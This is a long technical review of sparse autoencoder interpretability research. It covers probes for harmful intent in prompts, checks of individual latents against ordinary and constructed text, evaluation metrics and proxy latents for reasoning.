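Harmful intent is a much vaguer concept than a first letter. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared three kinds of probe for it, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources. Both sets included harmful prompts with extra text meant to get the model to comply. They also included harmless prompts that contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as counting its words. In both cases, the test set used different added text, so a probe could not succeed just by matching text from the training data.

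| Probe | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | poor fit | generally well below the dense probe |
| About 20 latents | good fit | distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |

According to the study's summary, about 20 latents were needed to fit the training data, but according to its results section, five or more already closed most of the gap. After further training of the SAEs on conversations with the model, the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases, and about half the gap closed overall.

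The dense probe did better on new data. The researchers had thought a probe limited to a few latents might transfer better, even if it fitted the training data less well, because it has less room to pick up incidental regularities. However, the dense probe benefited from the earlier clean-up of question marks and other formatting differences, which relied on latents. Without that clean-up, it would presumably have learned those differences too and done worse on new data.

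### Where latents did better

In their study of bioweapon prompts, Bricken and colleagues found that latents transferred better than raw activations to prompts translated into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, or rewritten in encodings such as base64. A classifier using latents had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations.

This is consistent with the failure of single latents, because their classifier could combine many latents. It suggests that a set of latents can recognize a topic across languages, even if the latent for "living room" cannot recognize a phrase. But the evidence is thin. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, the SAE's training text was heavily weighted towards biology, and raw activations did slightly better on the set they call "human".

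Their method of combining tokens may also have favoured latents. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and did the same for each entry of the raw activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this is a weak way to use raw activations, because a single entry is unlikely to be meaningful. Taking the maximum of each entry separately produces a vector that may not resemble the activations at any token.

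They tried a stronger alternative that learns which tokens matter. It has one direction $q$ for weighting the tokens and another, $v$, for scoring them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on which methods were allowed:

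| SAE probes | Probes on raw activations | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest activation in the prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two | last token or learned weighting | 8.7% |

Using the whole prompt gave probes on the latents an advantage over probes on raw activations, but most of it disappeared when the raw-activation probes could use the whole prompt too. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not test whether a stronger baseline would close the gap between 0.90 and 0.96 on the translated and encoded prompts. In their own comparison on altered prompts, which included three tasks with translations, logistic regression often did better than the SAE probe, but both used only the last token.

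### Could a clean latent for harmful intent exist?

A good dense probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the SAE should have a latent for it. The same gap between probes and single latents appears outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe on all 256 dimensions of a physics model's activations predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for that property.

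Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for their result, and suspect that several are true at once. Each has a different implication for whether a clean latent could exist:

| Explanation | Could a clean latent exist? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts | no, even in a perfect SAE | a dense probe or a narrower concept |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts badly | yes, if the model has a direction for harmful intent | better SAE training |
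| Important directions are missing from the dictionary | yes, on the same condition | a larger dictionary or more relevant training text |
| The SAE represents correlates as well as it represents the concept | yes, and it may exist already | removing the correlates |

Single latents fitted the training data poorly, which suggests that these SAEs had no clean latent for harmful intent. Such a latent would have fitted the data almost perfectly, and any correlate that the search chose over it would have fitted them at least as well, so correlates alone cannot explain the poor fit. Correlates could still explain why probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did worse on new prompts, although the researchers had already removed the correlates they noticed.

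There is more direct evidence that the SAE misses some directions. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On test prompts like those used in training, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary dense probe's. On the new prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on conversations. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt. Most of the information survived, since an AUC of about 0.95 is still high, so the loss does not explain why the concept was so hard to find in one latent.

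Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as one using latents. They suggest that this error may contain a little of every latent's direction, because the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the SAE is missing important directions.

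*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a direction can stay missing from an SAE. If a concept's strength varies widely while the existing latents are off, small changes to those latents may not reduce the training loss, so training can converge without the SAE representing the concept. The paper also applied an SAE trained on web text to other datasets, and whitespace in code showed the clearest signs of missing structure. An SAE may therefore leave out distinctions that matter little in its training text, which is consistent with the improvement Smith and colleagues saw after further training on conversations.

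The same improvement would also be expected if the SAE had learned the concept badly. Results from newer SAE designs do little to settle which explanation is right. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that did better than the available alternatives on the sparse probing tests in SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, but only marginally better on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones when each probe used only the top latent.

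*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that SAEs lose part of the structure of concepts. It measured how similar two inputs are by counting the active latents they share, and compared the results with human judgements of how concepts are related. This measure matched the human judgements less closely than similarity computed from the raw activations. But counting shared latents ignores how strongly they fire, which may account for some of the difference.

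If harmful intent is not a simple concept for the model, better SAEs will not help. Suppose that harmful prompts come in ten equally common kinds, and that the model has a separate direction for each kind but none for harmful intent in general. A perfect latent for one kind would fire on a tenth of the harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so its AUC would be only 0.55. A dense probe could add the ten directions and reach an AUC of 1. DeepMind's data could fit this picture only if there were fewer kinds or the kinds overlapped a good deal, since five latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on the training data.

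The experiments on bioweapon prompts give this explanation some support. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a prompt by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions about latents. One question in a simplified tree was whether a latent for dangerous pathogens had fired. The trees did worse than logistic regression, which can add up weak evidence from many latents. This may be because no short rule captures the labels, but a tree could also do worse because each question relies on a latent that fails to fire on some relevant prompts.

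Smith and colleagues point out that the dense probe transferred well to new data, which counts against one version of this explanation, that harmful intent is just a loose category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the prompts. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports similar transfer, with probes for harmful intent reaching an AUC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found even better transfer but questioned whether it points to a single feature. Probes trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 small models, and they also worked on prompt collections left out of training. But the probes' direction depended on how the activations were read. In the four chat models, the direction found by taking the highest value of each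 entry across the prompt was about 73 degrees from the one found using only the last token. Each direction still had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations read the other way.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method "rather than a unique computational feature". The study did not use SAEs, and its main experiments used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it does not show that DeepMind's model lacks a direction for harmful intent. But it weakens the inference that, because a dense probe performs very well, there is a single direction that an SAE should have found.

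## Checking a latent against ordinary text

A search returns a best latent whether or not the SAE has a clean one for the concept, so researchers need to check how that latent behaves outside the contrast set. The easiest way is to run ordinary text through the model and record where the latent fires. This can show that the latent fires on unrelated text and, if the text is labeled for the concept, that it misses some cases. But it cannot show whether the latent responds to the concept or to something that always appears with it in the text, and it gives little evidence about whether the model uses the latent.

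### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually begin by reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly. These are the extreme cases in one corpus, and another corpus may have different ones. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports this problem in an earlier language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron could seem to share one simple theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different corpus.

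The strongest examples also hide the weaker firings. Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic until someone reads the examples that activate them less strongly. Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times in a corpus, as follows:

| Activation | Firings | Share about Italy |
|---|---|---|
| about 8 | 50 | 100% |
| about 4 | 150 | 80% |
| about 1 | 800 | 10% |

Only 250 of the latent's 1,000 firings are on text about Italy, so its precision is 25%. But the 20 strongest examples would all be about Italy, so a reader who saw only those would name it an Italy latent.

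Automatic descriptions have the same fault if they rely on the same examples. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI had a language model describe latents from SAEs trained on GPT-2. Descriptions based only on the top examples were too narrow, and were worse at predicting when the latents fired than descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activation.

### Sampling from every activation level

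In a blind comparison of latents and neurons, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and took examples from each. The annotator judged whether each interval fitted a single hypothesis about the unit. Intervals with stronger activation fitted better. The researchers suggest that a latent whose direction is slightly wrong could cause this pattern by firing inconsistently at weak activations.

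This procedure shows where a latent's meaning changes, but it does not measure precision. In the example above, the average over the three levels is 63%, but this counts the 50 strong firings as much as the 800 weak ones. To estimate precision, researchers need to weight each level by its number of firings or draw firings at random.

They can also weight each firing by its strength. The latent's activations add up to 1,800, of which 960, or 53%, occur on text about Italy. The 53% better reflects the latent's effect on the model, since strong firings usually change the output more. The unweighted 25% is more relevant to someone who wants an alarm that goes off whenever the latent fires.

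The sample also has to be large enough. If all *n* randomly drawn firings are on the concept, the precision is, with 95% confidence, at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If every firing in a random sample fits the concept, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the latent's precision is 86% for 20 firings, 94% for 50 and 99% for 300. So even if a reader draws 20 firings at random, rather than from the top activations, and all of them fit, about one in seven of the latent's firings could still be unrelated to the concept.

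A sample can only show how a latent fires on the kinds of text in the corpus. A latent found with news headlines also needs testing on code, conversations, other languages and whatever else the detector will be used on. Reporting precision separately for each kind of text helps, because the pooled figure depends on how common the concept and the unrelated material are.

### The latent for Arabic script

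The latent for Arabic script in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues is a good model for such a check. The researchers did not have to label text by hand, because the characters of Arabic script occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. They scored each piece of text *s* by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole:

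$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The latent's precision of 81%, given earlier, comes from this score. Precision is higher when the latent fires more strongly. A latent that fired at random would have a precision of 0.13%.

For recall, the researchers give an indirect measure, a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the score over 40 million tokens. If both were either on or off, the correlation for such a rare concept would be close to

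$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

and the recall would be about 0.68. That is only a rough guide, because the latent's activation varies in strength.

Some of the misses followed a pattern. In the sampled text, the latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent fired in exactly those places. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent fires only on the second, and a different latent fires on the first. Finding these gaps requires a list of the places where the concept occurs, not just the places where the latent fires. Here, that list came from the Unicode blocks.

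Varied text also helped to name the latent. It fires on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so it represents the script rather than the language. It would have been impossible to tell which if Arabic had been the only language in the corpus written in that script.

The automatic labels also had faults. A latent that fires on DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with a similar score. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and found that the latent was right in nearly all of them, because the formula missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation. For base64, a way of encoding data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. The researchers mainly blame the formula, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, even though a separate latent fires on those.

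The researchers chose these latents because a formula could define their concepts. Harmful intent has no such formula, so someone has to judge the sampled text and may get it wrong.

### Scoring a description

Researchers often use automated interpretation because they have thousands of latents to check. Bricken and colleagues point out a weakness in versions that test a description on a mix of the latent's top examples and random text. Most latents rarely fire on random text, so the test mainly measures whether the model can tell strong firings from none.

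EleutherAI tried two simpler tests. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides which of several texts activate the latent. The test uses 50 texts that do, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 random texts that do not. Fuzzing tests whether the description also identifies the right tokens within a text. All 70 texts activate the latent and contain marked tokens. The marks are on the tokens where the latent fires in 50 texts and on other tokens in the remaining 20, and the judge decides which texts are marked correctly.

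A judge who accepted every mark would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correctly and wrongly marked texts and would give such a judge 50%. This mattered because the actual judge model largely failed to recognize the wrongly marked texts.

Detection is also a weak test of precision. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the judge will make few mistakes because 20 random texts will seldom contain the word. Texts that activate latents with similar directions would be harder to tell apart from texts that activate this one. EleutherAI's first version of a test using such texts did not fully account for latents that fire together.

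A high score shows that a description fits the latent, not that the latent represents the concept. For example, the description "full stops" would score very well for the latent that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones. To test whether a latent represents a concept, researchers can give the judge the concept's name instead of the generated description. For latent 50817, they could compare the scores of "places in Italy" and "names of researchers and scientific authors".

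A low score is harder to interpret, because the latent may be polysemantic, the description may be poor, or the latent's meaning may lie in its effect on the output. For example, EleutherAI describes a latent in the language model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but its direction raises the probability of words such as "she" and "her". A test based only on the input would make this latent seem uninterpretable.

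### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the description from the test. They showed the judge four short texts that activate a latent and one that activates other latents but not this one. The judge had to find the odd one out, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The two researchers took the test for 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest firings. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can replace a human judge reasonably well.

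The test can identify a latent whose firings have nothing in common, but it is lenient towards one with two clear meanings. Suppose a latent fires equally often on Italy and on code, and a judge looks for the text that has no partner. If the four texts split two and two, or all have the same meaning, only the intruder lacks a partner and the judge finds it. If they split three and one, two texts lack a partner and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is

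$$\frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

which is higher than the average for real latents. If only a tenth of the firings were on code, the score would be about 0.85. A latent with many unrelated meanings would score close to 0.2.

Another version of the test checks whether a latent's weak firings resemble its strong ones. All five texts activate the latent, but one does so at a different level. If the latent means the same thing at every level, the judge should do no better than chance at finding the intruder. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of firings and the intruder from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. This supports the warning about top examples, although a weakly activating text may also look different because it contains a fainter form of the same meaning. When the intruder was a strong firing among four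 weak ones, Llama did worse than chance, at about 13%. Paulo and Belrose had expected the two cases to be about equally difficult if strength reflected the degree of a single property.

### Latents that do most of the firing

Researchers often judge a whole SAE by scoring a random sample of its latents and taking the average. Smith and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, because the average gives little weight to a small number of opaque latents that fire very often. They explored weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$:

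$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In the earlier example of an SAE with 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10, ten latents each fire on half of all tokens and the rest on about 0.5% each. If the ten frequent latents are impossible to interpret and score 0, while the other 990 score 1, the ordinary average is 0.99. But the ten produce half of all firings, so the weighted score is 0.5. On a typical token, a reader could not explain about five of the ten active latents.

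The weighted score depends on the text used to measure it, since latents that are common in conversations may be rare on web pages. Smith and colleagues found their description scores hard to interpret for this reason when they compared SAEs for a chat model. The score also describes the SAE as a whole, so a latent for Italy could be excellent in an SAE with a low score, or fire mostly on code in an SAE with a high one.

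### Comparing latents with human labels

If people have labelled many concepts in a collection, researchers can skip the descriptions and compare the labels directly with the latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on vision models. One of its collections contains photographs of birds labelled for traits such as belly pattern.

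The method treats each latent as on or off and finds the one with the highest F1 for a label. Because a concept may be split across several latents, the method also builds small groups. After choosing a latent, it removes the labelled cases that latent covers, finds the latent that best matches the remaining cases, and combines the two so that either one counts as a detection. It stops when adding another latent no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group reaches a set size, which was three in the main experiments.

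Grouping latents helps because a concept can be split among several of them. Suppose 60 tokens begin with a lowercase "l" and 40 with a capital "L", and each kind has a latent that fires on exactly those tokens. For the letter L as a whole, the lowercase latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. After the method sets those 60 tokens aside, the capital latent matches the other 40 exactly, and the pair reaches an F1 of 1. In the experiments, groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents, but they still did much worse than classifiers trained directly on the models' activations.

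A large dictionary has more chances to match a label by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size with random weights. This comparison also exposed problems in other measures. One measure scores a latent by how similar the images that activate it are, and it gave trained and untrained SAEs nearly the same scores. Another measures how well an SAE preserves the relations between neighbouring inputs, and it gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained one.

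Matching a latent against labels can reveal stray firings and missed cases within the labelled collection, but it cannot rule out a proxy. A latent that tracks a bird's usual background, for example, may match a label for the bird's colouring. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues edited single attributes in images and measured the latents' response. They found that a better match on ordinary images did not always mean a better latent for the concept. In one type of SAE trained on the birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to the edits peaked with far fewer latents and then fell sharply.

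### Words with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test made of 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word with more than one meaning. In half of the pairs the word has the same sense, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half the senses differ, as when one of the sentences is about astronauts in outer "space". The test checks whether the same latent fires most strongly on the word in both sentences, which should happen only if the sense is the same.

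In experiments with GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with the number of latents but levelled off at around 49,000, or 64 for each dimension of the activation vector. SAEs with the plain encoder, which sets only negative values to zero, had the highest F1. Designs with an adjustable threshold came next, followed by those that fix the number of active latents. Researchers developed both of these designs to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, so improving that balance does not guarantee latents that distinguish meanings.

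Useless SAEs can do well on some of these scores. An SAE whose strongest latent was chosen at random would almost always give two different latents, so it would be right on nearly all pairs with different senses. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed that a random SAE gets the highest possible score on that measure. An SAE that always gave the same latent would be right on every pair with the same sense. Its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1, so it would get an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing any senses.

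PS-Eval can reveal a latent that combines two senses of one word, but because it compares only sentences that share a word, it can't show whether a latent for outer space also fires on code. It also considers only the most active latent, which may respond to something other than the word's meaning.

### Coherence without labels

Most collections have no labels for the concept of interest. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) propose a score that needs no labels. They tested it on vision models and on models that combine images and text. They assume that inputs that activate a monosemantic latent tend to have many other active latents in common. For example, images that activate a latent for wings often also activate latents for beaks and feathers.

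For each latent, they draw up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it and compare the sets of latents active on the two images, $B_1$ and $B_2$:

$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

The latent's score is the average over the pairs. If two images each activate ten latents and have five in common, the pair contributes 5/15, or 0.33.

To see whether coherence matters in practice, Filus and Pokuciński trained classifiers on the latents to recognize 100 kinds of object. For each kind, they set the latent with the largest weight to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. The correlation between an SAE's average coherence and the fall in accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 across three models, with 18 SAEs trained on each. For CLIP, one of the three models, the correlation was no longer significant when they set 16 or 32 latents to zero. An older score, which uses a separate model to measure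 how similar the images are, did better for the vision model DINOv3.

The deletion test supports the score less than these correlations suggest. SAEs that allowed few active latents tended to have higher coherence and larger drops in accuracy, so sparsity may explain much of the relationship. The researchers also removed latents only from the input of their own classifiers, so the test doesn't show what the original model uses.

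A coherence score could reveal that a latent fires on both Italy and code, because the two kinds of text would activate few other latents in common. But the score would also be low for some monosemantic latents. Question marks occur in texts on every subject, so a latent that fired on all of them and on nothing else could still have low coherence. The score might also be high for a proxy with a narrow subject, such as academic formatting.

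### Latents from untrained models

A latent can also have a clear meaning without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. The scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

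The researchers also made a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance. A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single token, such as "file". That latent is easy to describe, and the description will score well.

To tell such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

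$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, measured on its strongest examples. The entropy of $q_t$ is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and about 2.1 for one that is equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. A latent that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, so a high value doesn't show that the latent represents a clean concept.

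Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, including code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretation of these. Description scores differed between the trained and shuffled models, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

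Researchers could use the same baseline when they search for a concept. If the best latent from a random copy of the model predicts the concept as well as the best latent from the trained model, the contrast set probably contains a clue in the tokens themselves. The full stop at the end of ChatGPT's texts would be one such clue, because a random model also distinguishes a full stop from a space. The comparison would not detect a proxy that the model had to learn, such as a general latent for academic writing.

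### Whether the latent reappears

If a latent exists only because of chance events in training, another training run may not produce it. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for counterparts to four of their latents:

| Latent | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
|---|---|
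| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |

These correlations are far higher than those between the latents and their best-matching neurons (0.18 for base64, for example). But the researchers chose the four latents because they were easy to analyse, so the results do not show how often an ordinary latent reappears.

A narrower test is to retrain the SAE from a different starting point on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose did this in an earlier paper, whose title states the result: *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). A latent that doesn't reappear may still be meaningful, since another SAE may split the same concept differently. But "the latent for Italy" may then be a feature of one SAE's dictionary rather than of the model.

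Stray firings can help to decide whether to train a new SAE on the same model or on a second one. If a latent for Italy fires on code because the two directions overlap in the model, a new SAE trained on that model will encounter the same overlap. A second model would probably have different overlaps, so if its Italy latent also fired on code, overlap would be a less likely explanation. In the second model of Bricken and colleagues, the latent for Arabic script was more precise at low activations than the original, which suggests that some of the original's weak stray firings were specific to one model or one SAE.

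A latent that reappears in every SAE may still be a proxy. Question marks are common in nearly any training text, so a latent for them is likely to appear in many SAEs, and each of these latents would predict harmlessness in the same flawed contrast set.

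## Testing a latent with inputs made for the purpose

If question marks and harmless prompts always occur together in a collection, more text from the same source cannot show whether a latent responds to the concept (harmlessness) or to the cue that accompanies it (the question mark). A researcher can test this by writing harmless prompts without question marks and harmful prompts with them.

### A test in two directions

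The test runs the latent on texts that contain the suspected cue without the concept, then on texts that contain the concept without the cue. For the concept "the writer corrects a mistake", a likely cue is the word "wait", which language models often write when they correct themselves while working through a problem step by step. The table shows how three latents would respond to some invented texts. The monosemantic latent fires on corrections, the polysemantic latent on corrections and code, and the proxy latent on the word "wait".

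| Text | Correction? | "Wait"? | Monosemantic latent | Polysemantic latent | Proxy latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 is 54. Wait, it is 56. | yes | yes | fires | fires | fires |
| Wait at the corner for the bus. | no | yes | silent | silent | fires |
| 7 × 8 is 54. No, it is 56. | yes | no | fires | fires | silent |
| The bus stops at the corner. | no | no | silent | silent | silent |
| import numpy as np | no | no | silent | fires | silent |

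The proxy latent responds differently from a clean latent to both "Wait at the corner" and "No, it is 56". The polysemantic latent responds to both texts as a clean latent would, and differs only on the line of code. A researcher who ran only the two-way test would miss this difference, so the checks on ordinary text are still necessary.

The test needs both kinds of input. A latent that fires on "Wait at the corner" may be a proxy for the word "wait", or it may be polysemantic and fire on both the word and corrections. A correction without "wait" distinguishes the two, because only the polysemantic latent fires on it. The French prompts for the "living room" latent were half of such a test, since they kept the reference to the room but removed the English phrase.

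Researchers can also build the test into the contrast set. If the set contains only texts like "Wait, it is 56" and "The bus stops at the corner", all three latents have an AUC of 1. If it contains equal numbers of corrections with "wait", corrections without it, other texts with "wait", and other texts without it, the proxy latent's AUC falls to 0.5.

### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the rest

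Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect proxies when the concept is a varied behaviour such as reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text contains a stable cue and that everything else about the reasoning changes from one text to the next. They write the activation vector as

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

Here $v$ is the cue's direction and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is the rest of the behaviour. It has a component along each of $m$ other directions, all orthogonal to $v$ and to each other, and each component is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. The average squared length of $g$ is therefore 1 for any $m$, but a larger $m$ makes each component smaller on average.

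Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each direction, and allow negative activations to keep the algebra simple. If $h$ has size $x$ in some direction, the best activation $z$ for that latent minimizes

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda\,|z|$$

For a positive $x$, the minimum is at $z = x - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore takes $\lambda/2$ off every activation and removes anything smaller. The cue loses this amount once. The rest of the behaviour can lose it in every one of its $m$ directions, where its typical size is only $b/\sqrt{m}$. The squared length of its activations, as an average share of the original, is

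$$2\left[(1+u^2)\,(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\varphi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives:

| Directions in the rest of the behaviour | Typical size in each | Share of the rest that the latents keep | Share of the cue that they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8% | 56% |
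| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 56% |

SAEs that fix the number of active latents have a similar limit. If the rest of the behaviour covers 1,000 directions and the SAE may use 10 latents, the paper's bound implies that the SAE keeps at most about 17% of that remainder on average.

This differs from absorption because the dictionary is perfect and the loss comes from the number of directions. The result also depends on the behaviour having no stable direction of its own. If the model had one direction for "reasoning is going on", with a steady strength, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. The analysis therefore explains how a search for reasoning could find only cues, but experiments would have to test whether reasoning is spread out in this way. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized, and it leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary.

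### Inserting words into other text

The experiments cover 22 configurations. The 14 main ones use three layers each of Google's Gemma 3 12B and 4B, and one layer of a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They use two collections of reasoning text, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. Six more use three other models, and two rank the latents by a different score.

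The latents in each configuration were ranked by comparing 1,000 pieces of reasoning text with 1,000 pieces of text from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens. In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 latents had an average Cohen's *d* between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

For each candidate, the researchers then listed the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages from the Pile. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or using them to replace random words. They compared the altered passages with unaltered ones and classified each latent by the method that raised its activation most. The table combines the 14 main configurations:

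| Rise in activation (Cohen's *d*) | Average share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| large (0.8 or more) | 44% | 23–66% |
| medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| negligible or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

In the final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ma and colleagues summarize this as 45% to 90% of candidates activating after a few words are inserted. That range includes the small rises. If the activations were normally distributed, an altered passage would outscore an unaltered one 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2 and 71% of the time at a *d* of 0.8. Including the other eight configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. The lowest figures come from Gemma 2, where few of the rises were large.

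Even a large rise in activation may still fall short of the level on real reasoning text. In one configuration, the median activation across candidates was 26 on unaltered passages, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so the typical candidate covered only about a third of the distance. The corresponding means were 417, 550 and 558. The last two are close, but a few very active latents dominate the means. Of the 14 main configurations, this one had the fewest candidates that responded to insertion.

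The results are very unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, a latent that ignored the inserted words would reach a *d* of 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that the paper describes a comparison only with unaltered text. Three stray words at the start of a news story make it odd, and some latents may respond to the oddness. Inserting three random words into the same passages would show how much of the rise comes from the disruption.

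A true latent for reasoning might also respond to the words, because people who read "First, I need to" expect planning to follow, and the model may predict it too. The latent would then represent reasoning but wrongly indicate it in this passage, which Harding calls misrepresentation. To rule this out, researchers need the other half of the test, which uses reasoning that lacks the words. Ma and colleagues ran that half only on latents that had not responded to the inserted words. Most of the candidates that did respond could therefore still be polysemantic, firing on both the words and something about the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

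The candidates also varied between the two text collections, which counts against their being general latents for reasoning. For each layer of the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from the mathematics text were also among the 100 from the general questions. Some difference is expected because the collections also differ in subject and style, but a general latent for reasoning should have done well on both.

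### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues examined latents that had not responded to the inserted words, up to 20 from each configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a latent's strongest tokens and some reasoning text that activated it, and asked what pattern the latent might detect. Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning text to remove the pattern but keep the content.

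The researchers ran these texts through the model they were studying. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the latent above half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped at three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds of five new texts of each kind.

They analysed 248 latents from the main configurations in this way. Gemini classified none as representing reasoning, and it was highly confident of this for 236 of them. The researchers published the texts for one configuration, from which these examples come:

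| Latent | Pattern that Gemini proposed | Activated by | Nearly silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 444 | nouns such as "process" and "topic" | an editor marking a badly written sentence | subtracting 27 from 100 by borrowing |
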